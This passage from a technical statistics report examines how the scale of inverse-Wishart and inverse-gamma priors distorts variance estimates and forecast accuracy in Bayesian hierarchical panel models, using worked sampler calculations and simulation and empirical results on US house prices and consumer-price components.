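| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) on τ² | 1.2 |
| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) on τ² | 0.6 |
| Inverse-gamma(0.0001, 0.0001) on τ² | 0.3 |

The inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior has 90 percent of its probability between 0.6 and 4.4 points, and the likelihood changes by less than a fifth over that range, so the posterior is nearly the same as the prior. Reducing ε does not help. The posterior keeps moving closer to zero, because its limit is not a probability distribution. The medians imply very different amounts of shrinkage. The first school's own estimate gets a weight of 10 percent at τ = 5 and less than 1 percent at τ = 1.2.

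Gelman preferred a flat prior on τ, but flat priors can also give an improper posterior, because of their mass at either very large or very small τ. With N units, the likelihood falls like 1/τ^(N−1) for large τ, so a flat prior on τ gives a proper posterior only with at least three units, and a flat prior on τ² needs at least four. A flat prior on log τ fails with any number of units because it has infinite mass near τ = 0, where the likelihood is positive, so all the posterior probability ends up at complete pooling.

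Even a proper posterior can be unreasonable. Gelman repeated the analysis with only the first three schools. Under the flat prior, the posterior had a long right tail, with about 14 percent of its probability above 100 points. A half-Cauchy prior with scale 25, a half-t distribution that peaks at zero and declines slowly, reduced this to about half a percent. Gelman therefore recommended the flat prior on τ in general and a half-t prior when there are fewer than about five units. By the 2018 blog post, Gelman had given up the flat prior and favoured a half-normal.

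No prior is uninformative on every scale. The inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) density has a sharp peak when plotted against τ but looks almost flat against log τ. Gelman treats a "noninformative" prior as a provisional reference model. If the posterior makes no sense, the analyst evidently knows something that the prior left out and should add it. Gelman also notes that the inverse-Wishart has similar problems to the inverse-gamma, and Pick concludes that neither family has an uninformative setting for panel models.

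### Simulations with a known covariance matrix

Alvarez and colleagues measured how much the default inverse-Wishart prior can distort estimates. They simulated pairs of normal variables, with five data sets for each combination of standard deviation (0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100, the same for both variables), correlation (between 0 and 0.99) and sample size (10, 50 or 250 pairs). They estimated the covariance matrix under the default prior, with ν = 3 and νS equal to the identity matrix, and under three alternative priors, one of which treats standard deviations and correlations separately.

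The inverse-Wishart prior worked well when the true standard deviation was 1 or more. When it was small, the estimates of the standard deviation were much too high and the estimated correlations were close to zero, even with 250 pairs. The other three priors had only a slight bias towards zero in small samples. Alvarez and colleagues present these results as plots, but the conjugate formula gives the size of the error. With a true correlation of 0.99, a typical sample leads to these estimates:

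| True standard deviation | Pairs | Estimated standard deviation | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 250 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 250 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The prior adds 1 to each variable's sum of squares and nothing to the sum of cross-products, which is why the estimated correlation shrinks so much toward zero. When the standard deviation is 0.01, it takes 10,000 pairs for the data's sum of squares to match the prior's, and even then the estimated correlation is only half the true one. Five data sets per combination would normally be few, but this error follows from the formula rather than from chance variation between data sets.

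Coefficients in economic panels are often small enough for this to matter. In the one-coefficient example used throughout, the standard deviation across units is 0.14.

### Where S could come from

Kass and Natarajan (2006) observe in *A Default Conjugate Prior for Variance Components in Generalized Linear Mixed Models* that researchers usually treat S as a guess at Σ but rarely have good scientific information to base it on. An exception is *Prior elicitation for Bayesian estimation of single-subject connectivity networks* (2026), which keeps the inverse-Wishart for correlations between brain regions and sets its parameters from what is already known about their level and variability, for instance from a large reference group of healthy people. Few forecasters have a second panel similar enough to their own to do the same.

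A popular shortcut is to set S to the maximum likelihood estimate of Σ from the same data. Kass and Natarajan tested this on 1,000 simulated data sets modelled on a laboratory experiment with 18 plates of bacteria. The simulations had a single variance, with a true value of 0.04. The 95 percent intervals for the variance missed the true value 19 percent of the time. The error of the estimate, on a measure that penalises underestimates most, was 0.89, against 0.09 for a prior centred on the true variance. Maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the variance, with an average estimate of 0.027 here, and the prior then pulls the posterior towards this estimate from the same data.

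Kass and Natarajan's own proposal sets S to a typical sampling variance of the units' estimates, which amounts to guessing that the units differ about as much as the noise in their estimates. It scored 0.12 in the same simulation, and S adjusts automatically to the units of measurement. However, S then also depends on the length of the sample. In the one-coefficient example, S would be 0.05 with 20 periods and 0.01 with 100, although the units differ by the same amount. Kass and Natarajan also concede that their simulation has only one variance, and that the choice of prior is likely to matter much more for a whole matrix.

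### Does the prior wash out?

Data can outweigh any reasonable prior for Σ, but only if there are enough units. Kass and Natarajan show that in a large sample, switching to another prior changes the estimates by about as much as changing one unit would.

Under the default, the prior adds (K + 1)S/N to the posterior mean, regardless of T. Similarly, in Pick's sampler, the conditional distribution of each variance has N + ν degrees of freedom however long the panel is. Even if T were infinite and the forecaster knew every unit's coefficients exactly, there would be only N draws from which to learn about Σ. With eight coefficients and S ten times the true variance, the estimate is six times the true variance for 18 units, 1.9 times for 100 and 9 percent too high for 1,000.

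These figures are the best case, because a real panel provides only noisy estimates of the coefficients. For one coefficient, N units with sampling variance V carry about as much information about τ² as

N × [τ² / (τ² + V)]²

units whose coefficients are known exactly. With τ² = 0.0208 and T = 20, a panel of 100 units is worth about nine. With T = 100 it is worth 46, and no number of periods can make it worth more than 100. The simulations of Alvarez and colleagues, where the variables themselves are observed, therefore understate how slowly the prior loses its influence in a panel.

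A long history also helps the forecast because the shrunken estimates approach the individual ones as T grows, as Pesaran and colleagues note for their empirical Bayes forecast. The prior may still distort the estimate of Σ, but the forecast then depends little on Σ. Zellner and Hong's growth panel, by contrast, has only 18 countries to outweigh the prior and only 20 years to limit its effect on the forecast.

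## How the prior's scale reaches the forecast: a worked calculation

The scale matrix S of the inverse-Wishart prior affects forecasts through the Gibbs sampler, although it does not appear in the forecast equation. The sampler uses S whenever it draws a new Σ, and uses that Σ whenever it draws the units' coefficients. One pass of the sampler shows where a badly chosen S enters, and a small calculation shows how much forecast error it causes.

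### One pass of the sampler

Pesaran and colleagues set out the sampler for the Lindley-Smith model with one noise variance for all units and these hyperpriors:

θ̄ ~ N(d, C)

Σ⁻¹ ~ Wishart(ν, (νS)⁻¹)

σ² ~ inverse-gamma(ν_σ/2, ν_σs²/2)

The sampler starts from least-squares estimates and then repeats four steps, each of which uses the latest values of the other unknowns.

Step 1, the unit-level coefficients: θ_i ~ N(B_i(W_i'y_i/σ² + Σ⁻¹θ̄), B_i), with B_i = (W_i'W_i/σ² + Σ⁻¹)⁻¹

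Step 2, the noise variance: σ² ~ inverse-gamma((NT + ν_σ)/2, (R + ν_σs²)/2), where R is the sum of squared residuals over all units and periods

Step 3, the common mean: θ̄ ~ N(H(Σ⁻¹ × sum of the θ_i + C⁻¹d), H), with H = (NΣ⁻¹ + C⁻¹)⁻¹

Step 4, the coefficient covariance matrix: Σ⁻¹ ~ Wishart(N + ν, (Q + νS)⁻¹), where Q is the sum over units of (θ_i − θ̄)(θ_i − θ̄)'

The mean in step 1 is the Lindley-Smith posterior mean for known Σ. The sampler adds random variation around it, with covariance matrix B_i, because the data leave each unit's coefficients uncertain. Steps 2 and 4 both add a sum of squares from the current draws to one from the prior.

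All four distributions are standard, so each draw is quick. For a model with two coefficients, Gelfand and colleagues produce a Wishart matrix from two gamma draws and one normal draw. *A Gentle Introduction to Bayesian Hierarchical Linear Regression Models* (2021) describes a sampler that gives each unit its own noise variance and draws those variances from a common distribution, which adds one more unknown to the cycle. The step for Σ has the same role in that sampler.

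Pesaran and colleagues run 1,500 passes and discard the first 500 because the starting values may still influence them. In each remaining pass they multiply the drawn θ_i by the unit's regressors for the coming period, and the forecast is the average of the 1,000 products. If a coefficient has a posterior variance of 0.03 and the draws are roughly independent, using 1,000 of them adds only about 0.00003 to the expected squared error.

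### Which of the priors matters

The sampler has three priors, and its steps show how much data each one is combined with. Pesaran and colleagues set ν_σ and s² to 0.1. With 100 units and 20 periods, step 2 combines 2,000 observations with a prior that counts as a tenth of an observation. The prior adds 0.01 to a sum of squares of about 2,000.

The prior on the common mean is nearly as weak. In step 3, the units' coefficients have precision N/Σ and the prior has precision 1/C. For a single coefficient with variance 0.09 across 100 units, N/Σ is about 1,100. Even the tightest prior that Pesaran and colleagues use, with C = 1, has a precision of only 1, so it gets less than a thousandth of the weight.

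Step 4 is different, because it learns only from the N units. The average draw of Σ⁻¹ is (N + ν)(Q + νS)⁻¹, and the inverse of that average is

Q/(N + ν) + νS/(N + ν)

so the prior adds νS/(N + ν) to the matrix. Pesaran and colleagues set ν equal to the number of coefficients, which is 3 in their simulations, and try S equal to 1, 10 and 100 times the identity matrix. With 100 units the prior then adds 0.029, 0.29 or 2.9 to each variance.

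Forecasts use the divisor N + ν because step 1 uses Σ⁻¹. The mean of Σ has the smaller divisor N + ν − K − 1, by the formula for the mean of an inverse-Wishart matrix in *Use of Wishart Prior and Simple Extensions for Sparse Precision Matrix Estimation*. With three coefficients and 100 units, this divisor is 99 instead of 103, a difference of 4 percent.

Whether 0.029 is large depends on the coefficient. In the simulated panels with moderate heterogeneity, Pesaran and colleagues set a variance of 0.5 for the intercepts, 0.1 for the coefficient on the outside regressor and 0.0208 for the coefficient on last period's outcome. If S is the identity matrix, its diagonal entries are 2, 10 and 48 times these variances, respectively. Even so, quantitative ecologists often use an identity matrix, according to the population ecology paper *Estimating correlations among demographic parameters in population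 models*.

Gelfand and colleagues chose their prior more carefully for their data on 30 rats. They set ν to 2 and gave S an entry of 100 g² for the intercepts and 0.1 (g/day)² for the growth rates. The prior therefore adds 6.25 to the intercept variance and 0.006 to the growth-rate variance. The rats' growth rates, measured from the first weighing to the last, have a variance of about 0.3, so the prior adds about 2 percent to it. With an entry of 100 for both coefficients, the prior would have added about twenty times the growth-rate variance in the data.

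### The feedback between steps 1 and 4

If the forecaster knew every unit's coefficients, the effect of S on Σ would be limited to νS/(N + ν). But the sampler has to draw the coefficients using the inflated Σ. A larger Σ pulls the θ_i less strongly towards the common mean, so they vary more. This increases Q the next time step 4 runs, which enlarges Σ again.

The calculation below approximates this effect for the one-coefficient example by replacing every random draw with its expected value and treating σ² and the common mean as known. It is this report's own calculation, not a published result. The true variance of the coefficients across units is τ² = 0.0208, and each unit's least-squares estimate has sampling variance V = 0.05, as with 20 periods and a noise variance of 1.

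Let u be the value of the coefficient variance that the sampler currently holds. Step 1 then puts the weight λ = u/(u + V) on the unit's own estimate. The drawn coefficients scatter around the common mean for two reasons. Their means are the shrunken estimates, with variance λ²(τ² + V), and the draws vary around those means with variance λV. Step 4 averages this scatter with the prior, so the next value of u is

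u = [N/(N + ν)] × [λV + λ²(τ² + V)] + νS/(N + ν)

With N = 100, ν = 3 and S = 1, the calculation starts from the true variance, u = 0.021. The first pass raises u to 0.049, because the prior adds 0.029. The next passes give 0.070, 0.081 and 0.085, and the sequence settles at 0.088. The final estimate is 0.067 above the true variance, more than twice what the prior added directly.

The table shows the value the sequence converges to for each of the three scales and includes four other methods for comparison. The excess error is λ²V + (1 − λ)²τ².

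| Method | Coefficient variance used | Weight on own data | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible weight | 0.021 | 0.29 | 0.0147 |
| Pooled forecast | 0 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Empirical Bayes, uncorrected plug-in | 0.071 | 0.59 | 0.021 |
| Hierarchical, S = 1 | 0.088 | 0.64 | 0.023 |
| Hierarchical, S = 10 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.040 |
| Hierarchical, S = 100 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.048 |
| Individual forecast | no limit | 1 | 0.050 |

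With S = 1 the hierarchical forecast is slightly worse than one that ignores the differences between units. With S = 100 it removes only about 3 percent of the individual forecast's excess error, whereas the best weight would remove 71 percent. The hierarchical forecast beats the individual forecast at all three scales, as does the uncorrected plug-in.

The feedback matters most when the prior's direct contribution is small. Even with no shrinkage, the scatter of the draws cannot exceed τ² + 2V, which is 0.12 here. That is large next to a direct contribution of 0.029 but trivial next to one of 2.9, so at S = 100 nearly all the distortion comes directly from the prior.

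### A formula for the resting point

Some algebra makes the result easier to read. Because λ = u/(u + V), the expected scatter of the draws is

λV + λ²(τ² + V) = u − λ²(u − τ²)

so one pass corrects only a fraction λ² of the error in u. If the prior added nothing, u would settle at the true variance, but slowly when λ is small. Putting the expression into the equation for u and solving gives

u = (Nλ²τ² + νS) / (Nλ² + ν)

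The resting point is a weighted average of the true variance and the prior's scale, in which the data count as Nλ² units and the prior as ν. At the true variance the 100 units count as only about nine, as in the previous section, so the prior's three units carry a quarter of the weight. At S = 1 the inflated u raises λ to 0.64, and the 100 units count as 41. The data therefore gain influence as the estimate rises above the true variance, which limits the feedback.

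If S equals τ², the estimate is exactly right in this approximation. The formula gives an excess error of 0.0150 when S is a quarter of τ² and 0.0153 when S is four times τ², compared with 0.0147 for the best weight. The hierarchical forecast becomes worse than the pooled one only when S exceeds about 0.65, or 31 times the true variance. So a forecaster needs only a rough idea of how much the coefficients vary, but the identity matrix is far too large a guess for a coefficient whose variance is 0.02.

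The approximation is more accurate than its derivation suggests. The resting points are also the peaks of the posterior density of log u in a panel whose estimates have exactly their expected scatter. With S = 1 and 100 units, the posterior standard deviation of log u is about 0.17, so the sampler's draws of u mostly stay within about 20% of 0.088. Variation of that size changes the weight λ by about 0.04.

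The calculation breaks down when S is much too small. With S = 0.001, about a twentieth of the true variance, the sequence can settle at either 0.0017, where each unit's own data get a weight of 3 percent, or 0.012, where they get 19 percent. The posterior then has two peaks, and we cannot tell from the expected values alone how the sampler divides its time between them.

The same feedback can work downwards, as it does in Lindley and Smith's joint-mode iteration. *Using Redundant Parameterizations to Fit Hierarchical Models* (Gelman, van Dyk and colleagues) describes standard samplers that get stuck near a variance of zero in this way. Its remedy is to add extra working parameters, which can help the sampler cover the posterior faster. They don't remove the influence of a badly chosen prior scale, because that influence is part of the posterior itself.

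### More units

More units reduce the prior's contribution in proportion. With 1,000 units and ν = 3, the prior adds 0.003, 0.030 or 0.30 for the three scales, and the same calculation gives these results:

| S | Coefficient variance used | Weight on own data | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.42 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.65 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.040 |

The rows for S = 10 and S = 100 nearly match the 100-unit rows for S = 1 and S = 10. When S is much larger than u, the resting point depends almost entirely on νS/N, so ten times as many units have the same effect as a scale ten times smaller. The threshold at which the pooled forecast becomes better also rises about ninefold, from 0.65 to 5.9.

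In the first row, the prior directly adds only 0.003, about a seventh of the true variance, yet the estimate is 0.016 too high because the feedback multiplies the direct contribution by more than five. The forecast is barely worse, since its excess error of 0.016 is close to the minimum of 0.0147.

Lowering ν also weakens the prior, but ν must exceed K − 1, so a model with more coefficients needs a larger ν. With the eight coefficients and 18 countries of Zellner and Hong's growth panel, setting ν = 8 would add 0.31 times S to each variance, compared with 0.029 times S for three coefficients and 100 units.

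### Why the MSFE moves so little, and when it moves more

Raising S from 1 to 100 roughly doubles the excess error, from 0.023 to 0.048. The MSFE rises only 2.5 percent, from 1.023 to 1.048, because it includes the noise variance of 1 for every method. Relative to the individual forecast's MSFE, the MSFE is 0.974, 0.990 and 0.998 at the three scales. The best possible weight would give 0.966, so the prior can at most eliminate a gain of 3.4 percent.

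The sensitivity is larger in short panels. The sampling variance V is 1/T in this example, and a forecaster who shrinks too little has to accept nearly all of it. Repeating the calculation with 100 units and other sample lengths gives the following:

| Periods per unit (T) | Excess error, best weight | Excess error, S = 1 | Excess error, S = 100 | Rise in MSFE from S = 1 to S = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
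| 10 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.094 | 5.9% |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.2% |

At T = 100 the estimate of the coefficient variance is still much too high (0.06 for S = 1), but this hardly matters because the correct weight on the unit's own data is already 0.68 and the remaining sampling error is small.

The effect also grows with the number of coefficients. If a model has three coefficients like the one in the example, with uncorrelated regressors, each adds its own excess error, so at T = 20, moving from S = 1 to S = 100 would raise the MSFE by 7 percent instead of 2.5.

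The regressors in the forecast period can have an even greater effect. An error in a coefficient enters the forecast multiplied by the regressor, so the excess error grows with the regressor's square. The calculations above assume a regressor with a typical size of 1. If its value is 2, moving from S = 1 to S = 100 raises the MSFE by 9 percent, and if it is 3, by 19 percent. If it is near zero, the prior on that coefficient hardly matters, because even a badly estimated slope contributes little to the forecast.

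In a regression with an intercept, what counts is the regressor's distance from its own past average. Pesaran and colleagues show that for one regressor unrelated to the noise, the individual forecast's excess error is

(σ²/T) × [1 + (x − x̄)²/s_x²]

where x is the regressor's value in the forecast period, and x̄ and s_x are its mean and standard deviation over the unit's history. One standard deviation from the mean, the excess error is twice its minimum, and three standard deviations away it is ten times as large. Shrinkage has more error to remove in those periods, and a prior that prevents shrinkage costs more.

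Their simulations show the same pattern for empirical Bayes forecasts. In panels of 20 periods with moderate heterogeneity, the MSFE ratio was 0.94 when the regressors were at their averages and 0.85 when they were one standard deviation away. With 100 periods, the two ratios were 0.998 and 0.992. Comparing priors by averaging over all periods can therefore hide much larger differences in unusual periods, such as during a sharp rise in house prices.

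## Experiments that changed only the prior: simulations, US house prices and consumer prices

In the March 2024 version of their paper, Pesaran and colleagues gave the hierarchical forecast a single prior, with S equal to the identity matrix. They preferred empirical Bayes because the hierarchical forecast took much longer to compute and, in most simulated panels, had errors up to 2 percent larger. For the January 2026 version, they ran the same model under three priors and reached a stronger conclusion, that accuracy "largely depends on the serendipitous choice of the prior". Unlike the comparisons on energy demand and migration, these runs changed only the prior and kept the panel, regressors and model fixed.

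### Three priors in simulated panels

Each prior sets a scale matrix S for Σ and a prior variance for the common mean θ̄. S is a multiple of the identity matrix, so S = 10 means ten times the identity. Pesaran and colleagues paired S = 1 with a variance of 1, S = 10 with a variance of 1,000,000 and S = 100 with a variance of 100. All three priors have the same ν, equal to the number of coefficients, and the same very weak prior on the noise variance. Pesaran and colleagues describe all three as weakly informative.

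The simulated units follow

y_it = α_i + β_i y_i,t−1 + γ_i x_it + ε_it

and the designs differ in how much the three coefficients vary across units:

| Design | Variance of α_i | Variance of γ_i | Variance of β_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepts only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.021 |
| Strong | 1 | 0.2 | 0.083 |

S = 1 equals the variance of the intercepts in the strong design. In every other case the scale is larger than the variance, often by a factor of ten or more.

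The panels have 100 or 1,000 units and 20, 50 or 100 periods. Because the sampler is slow, Pesaran and colleagues simulated each design 1,000 times for the hierarchical model, instead of the 10,000 times they used for the other methods. The noise is skewed, and its variance averages 1 but differs between units. The hierarchical model assumes normal noise with one variance for all units, so both assumptions are false here, as they would be in most real panels. In half the runs, γ_i is also correlated with the unit's average x.

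The table gives MSFE ratios for 50 periods, with γ_i uncorrelated with x and forecast-period regressors one standard deviation from their averages.

| Units | Design | S = 1 | S = 10 | S = 100 | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Intercepts only | 0.949 | 0.971 | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| 100 | Moderate | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| 100 | Strong | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.983 | 0.978 |
| 1,000 | Intercepts only | 0.933 | 0.951 | 0.972 | 0.947 |
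| 1,000 | Moderate | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.969 | 0.965 |
| 1,000 | Strong | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.964 | 0.969 |

In every row, the ratio rises or stays level as S grows, and S = 100 gives the forecast closest to the individual one. This order matches the worked calculation. Correlation between γ_i and x changes each ratio by at most 0.005.

The calculation also predicted that using ten times as many units would have about the same effect as making the scale ten times smaller. In the design where only intercepts vary, S = 10 with 1,000 units gives 0.951 and S = 1 with 100 units gives 0.949. S = 100 with 1,000 units gives 0.972 and S = 10 with 100 units gives 0.971.

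The prior matters most when only the intercepts vary. Moving from S = 1 to S = 100 then raises the MSFE by about 4 percent, with either 100 or 1,000 units. In the strong design, the same change raises it by 1.3 percent with 100 units and 0.2 percent with 1,000. When the slopes differ a lot, the estimated variance is already well above zero because of the data, and the prior adds comparatively little to it.

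When all units have the same slopes, the right weight on a unit's own slope estimate is zero, but no inverse-Wishart prior can produce that weight. If the slope estimates have a sampling variance of 0.02, as with 50 periods and a regressor of variance 1, the formula for the sampler's resting point under S = 1 gives the unit's own estimate a weight of 0.73 with 100 units and 0.44 with 1,000. With two such slopes, this adds about 0.021 to the MSFE with 100 units and 0.008 with 1,000. The simulations agree quite well. The random effects forecast, which imposes equal slopes, has a ratio of 0.924 with 100 units and 0.925 with 1,000. The ratios for the hierarchical forecast with S = 1 are higher by 0.025 and 0.008.

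The prior hardly matters when the regressors are at their averages. With 50 periods and 100 units, all three priors give ratios between 0.985 and 0.997 in every design.

### Short panels, and why empirical Bayes can lose

The hierarchical forecast sometimes beats empirical Bayes even with a poor prior. With 20 periods, 100 units, strong heterogeneity and regressors away from their averages, the hierarchical forecast with S = 10 has a ratio of 0.806, compared with 0.874 for empirical Bayes. With 100 periods, the S = 10 ratio is 0.994, and there is little left to gain from any method. With 1,000 units that differ only in their intercepts, the ratios at 20 periods are 0.759 for S = 10 and 0.810 for empirical Bayes.

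This is surprising, because S = 10 is between 10 and 120 times the true variances in the strong design. Part of the explanation is probably that empirical Bayes also has problems in short panels. It estimates each unit's noise variance from only 17 degrees of freedom, and the skewed noise makes those estimates even less reliable. It also estimates Σ from the scatter of the least-squares estimates. Some units' x values are so persistent that they barely move in 20 periods, which can make their slope estimates extreme, and a few extreme estimates can inflate Σ for the whole panel. The hierarchical model estimates a single noise variance from all 2,000 observations, which is wrong for most units but very stable. Extreme estimates also have less influence on its Σ, because the sampler computes Σ from coefficients it has already shrunk.

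In their March 2024 simulations, Pesaran and colleagues tested panels of 50, 100 and 1,000 identical units. With 20 periods and S = 1, the hierarchical ratio fell from 0.858 to 0.853 and then 0.814. Empirical Bayes stayed at about 0.85 because its estimate of Σ includes the sampling variance however many units there are. The hierarchical results come from 500 simulated panels per design, so the difference between 0.858 and 0.853 may be due to chance, but the drop to 0.814 is too large for that.

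### House prices in 362 metropolitan areas

Pesaran and colleagues also applied the three priors to real data. The house-price panel covers 362 US metropolitan areas, with quarterly data from 1975 to early 2023. They forecast each area's quarterly change in real house prices from the previous quarter's change in the area, in areas within 100 miles, in its region and in the country. With an intercept, the model has five coefficients per area. They re-estimated these for every forecast on the latest 60 quarters, and made 128 forecasts per area between 1991 and 2023.

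The supplement to the January 2026 version compares thirteen methods, six of which are in the table. The last column gives the share of areas for which each method had the smallest MSFE of all thirteen.

| Method | MSFE ratio | Ratio, predictors near average | Ratio, predictors one s.d. away | Areas improved | Best of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, S = 1 | 0.908 | 0.970 | 0.914 | 91% | 26% |
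| Hierarchical, S = 10 | 0.939 | 0.972 | 0.939 | 94% | 2% |
| Hierarchical, S = 100 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.976 | 94% | 0.3% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.901 | 0.955 | 0.881 | 94% | 8% |
| Pooled | 0.920 | 1.162 | 0.947 | 61% | 11% |
| Equal average of individual and pooled | 0.878 | 0.982 | 0.879 | 91% | 16% |

All three priors beat the individual forecasts, but the gain falls by about three quarters, from 9.2 percent with the best prior (S = 1) to 2.2 percent with the worst (S = 100).

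S = 1 was the best method in more areas than any other, although empirical Bayes had a lower average error. A method's share of wins depends on which other methods are included. Empirical Bayes was best in 18.5 percent of areas in the main text, which compares eight methods and includes no hierarchical forecasts. Its share fell to 8 percent when Pesaran and colleagues added five methods, probably in part because S = 1 produces similar forecasts and is often slightly more accurate.

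S = 100, which shrinks less than S = 1, improved the forecasts for slightly more areas, but the average improvement was only a quarter as large. Significance tests can mislead here, because choosing a prior by its test statistic would mean choosing the one with the smallest gain. Pesaran and colleagues used the Diebold-Mariano test, a standard test of whether two forecasting methods differ in average squared error. A more negative statistic is stronger evidence against the individual forecasts, and for the whole panel it was −30.1 for S = 100 and −27.9 for S = 1. The improvement was significant in 213 areas for S = 100 and in 182 for S = 1. S = 100 probably does better on the test because its forecasts are the individual forecasts moved slightly in a helpful direction, quarter after quarter, so the difference in squared error is small but very steady.

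An equal average of the individual and pooled forecasts was the simplest method in the table and the most accurate. It needs no prior and no estimate of Σ, and it cut the MSFE by 12 percent. But it isn't a safe substitute for the hierarchical forecast in general. In the simulations with 100 units, 50 periods and regressors away from their averages, its MSFE ratios were 0.935, 0.974 and 1.042 for the three degrees of heterogeneity. It was therefore worse than the individual forecasts when heterogeneity was strong, while the hierarchical forecast with S = 1 was never worse than them.

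### Consumer prices in 187 categories

The second panel contains up to 187 components of the US consumer price index, measured monthly from 1967 to 2022. The regression for each price series has seven coefficients: an intercept; inflation one, two and twelve months earlier; a common factor extracted from all the series; a default yield that reflects credit risk; and the gap between long and short interest rates. The estimation window is again 60 observations, and there are up to 599 forecasts per series. Inflation in these categories is much harder to predict than house prices. The pooled regression explains about 20 percent of the variation, compared with over 80 percent for house prices.

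| Method | MSFE ratio | Ratio, predictors near average | Ratio, predictors one s.d. away | Series improved | Best of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, S = 1 | 0.951 | 0.973 | 0.962 | 87% | 16% |
| Hierarchical, S = 10 | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.979 | 90% | 3% |
| Hierarchical, S = 100 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 91% | 0.5% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.892 | 0.991 | 0.926 | 98% | 23% |
| Pooled | 0.878 | 1.013 | 0.971 | 44% | 19% |
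| Equal average of individual and pooled | 0.895 | 0.984 | 0.945 | 80% | 17% |

The three priors rank in the same order as for house prices, and S = 100 again loses about three quarters of the gain from S = 1. But even S = 1 achieves less than half the gain of empirical Bayes, whereas it came close to matching empirical Bayes in the house-price panel. When the predictors are near their averages, however, all three hierarchical forecasts are about as good as empirical Bayes or better.

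Units of measurement may explain part of the gap. The individual inflation forecasts have an MSFE of 0.000155, or a typical error of 0.012, which implies that Pesaran and colleagues measured monthly inflation as a fraction (1 percent is 0.01). The house price forecasts have an MSFE of 2.8, or a typical error of 1.7, which makes sense only in percentage points. Setting S = 1 therefore has a very different meaning for the intercepts in the two panels.

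By the formula νS/(N + ν), S = 1 adds 0.036 to the variance of the consumer-price intercepts, which is a standard deviation of 0.19, or 19 percentage points of inflation per month. The sampling error of a 60-month average is only about 0.0016, so the sampler would put practically all the weight on each series' own intercept. For house prices, S = 1 adds 0.014, a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points. This is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.22, so substantial pooling is still possible. Empirical Bayes avoids the problem because it estimates Σ from the data, so Σ changes with the units. These comparisons assume that the sampler received the data in the units in which Pesaran and colleagues report the errors.

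### One noise variance for rent and petrol

Besides the prior for Σ, the methods differ in how they treat noise variance. The hierarchical model gives all units the same variance, while empirical Bayes estimates one for each unit. This matters little if the units are about equally noisy, but consumer price series are not, since energy prices move far more from month to month than rents do.

The hierarchical model puts the wrong weight on a series' own estimate of the coefficient on last month's inflation when the series is much quieter or more volatile than average. With 60 months of data, the sampling variance of this coefficient is roughly 1/60, or 0.017, for any series, because the variance of the regressor scales with the variance of the noise. But the model calculates the sampling variance from the common noise variance, so the result is ten times too large for a series with a tenth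 of that noise variance and ten times too small for a series with ten times as much. If the coefficient variance in the sampler is 0.05, the weight on the series' own estimate should be 0.75 in both cases, but the model gives 0.23 for the quiet series and 0.97 for the volatile one.

So the model pools quiet series far too much and volatile series hardly at all. The volatile series dominate the average MSFE, and pooling seems to help them most. The pooled forecast has one of the lowest average MSFEs in the table, although it improves forecasts for only 44 percent of the series. Barely pooling the volatile series therefore loses most of the available gain.

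In the March 2024 version, Pesaran and colleagues report how the MSFE ratios vary across individual series when S = 1, and the results fit this explanation. In the worst 1 percent of consumer-price series, which is about two series, the hierarchical forecast's MSFE was at least 34 percent higher than the individual forecast's. For empirical Bayes, the figure was 0.4 percent. In the house-price panel, the two methods had similar worst cases, 5 and 7 percent. The hierarchical model evidently does much worse on some consumer-price series in a way that it does not on house prices, and unequal noise is the obvious candidate for the cause.

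The gap of 0.059 between S = 1 and empirical Bayes for consumer prices therefore combines the effects of the scale S, the units of measurement and the single noise variance. The published results do not separate these effects, so the gap does not measure how much the prior matters. Comparing the three hierarchical forecasts with one another shows the prior's effect more clearly, because they all make the same noise assumption.

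### Two priors changed at once

That comparison also has a weakness, because the prior variance of θ̄ changes along with S. This should make no difference in the simulations, because 100 units provide far more information about the common mean than even the tightest of the three priors.

For consumer prices there is a partial check. The March 2024 version used S = 1 with a prior variance of 1,000,000 for θ̄, a combination that is missing from the January 2026 version. The individual, pooled and empirical Bayes results for this panel are identical in the two versions, so the data and the evaluation appear to be the same. Lining up the hierarchical results gives the following:

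| Version | S | Prior variance of θ̄ | MSFE ratio, consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0.951 |
| March 2024 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.968 |
| January 2026 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.970 |
| January 2026 | 100 | 100 | 0.987 |

Moving from S = 1 to S = 10 with the prior on θ̄ held fixed changes the ratio by only 0.002, while tightening the prior on θ̄ with S held at 1 changes it by 0.017. Taken at face value, the prior on the common mean accounts for most of the difference between the S = 1 and S = 10 results of 2026. The sampler's formulas suggest the opposite, because with 187 series and a coefficient variance of 0.05, the units have a precision of 3,740 against 1 for the prior.

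The house-price results support the same conclusion, although the 2024 version covers a shorter period for them, starting in 2000. In that version, the hierarchical ratio was 0.032 higher than the empirical Bayes ratio with S = 1 and the loose prior on θ̄. In the 2026 version, the gap was 0.007 with S = 1 and the tight prior, and 0.038 with S = 10 and the loose prior.

Either the common mean matters more in real panels than the formulas imply, or the code for the hierarchical forecast changed between the two versions. The second explanation seems more likely, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. The result for S = 100 is more reliable. Its prior on θ̄ is tighter than the one paired with S = 10, which if anything should help, but its forecasts are still worse in both panels, so the larger scale must be responsible.

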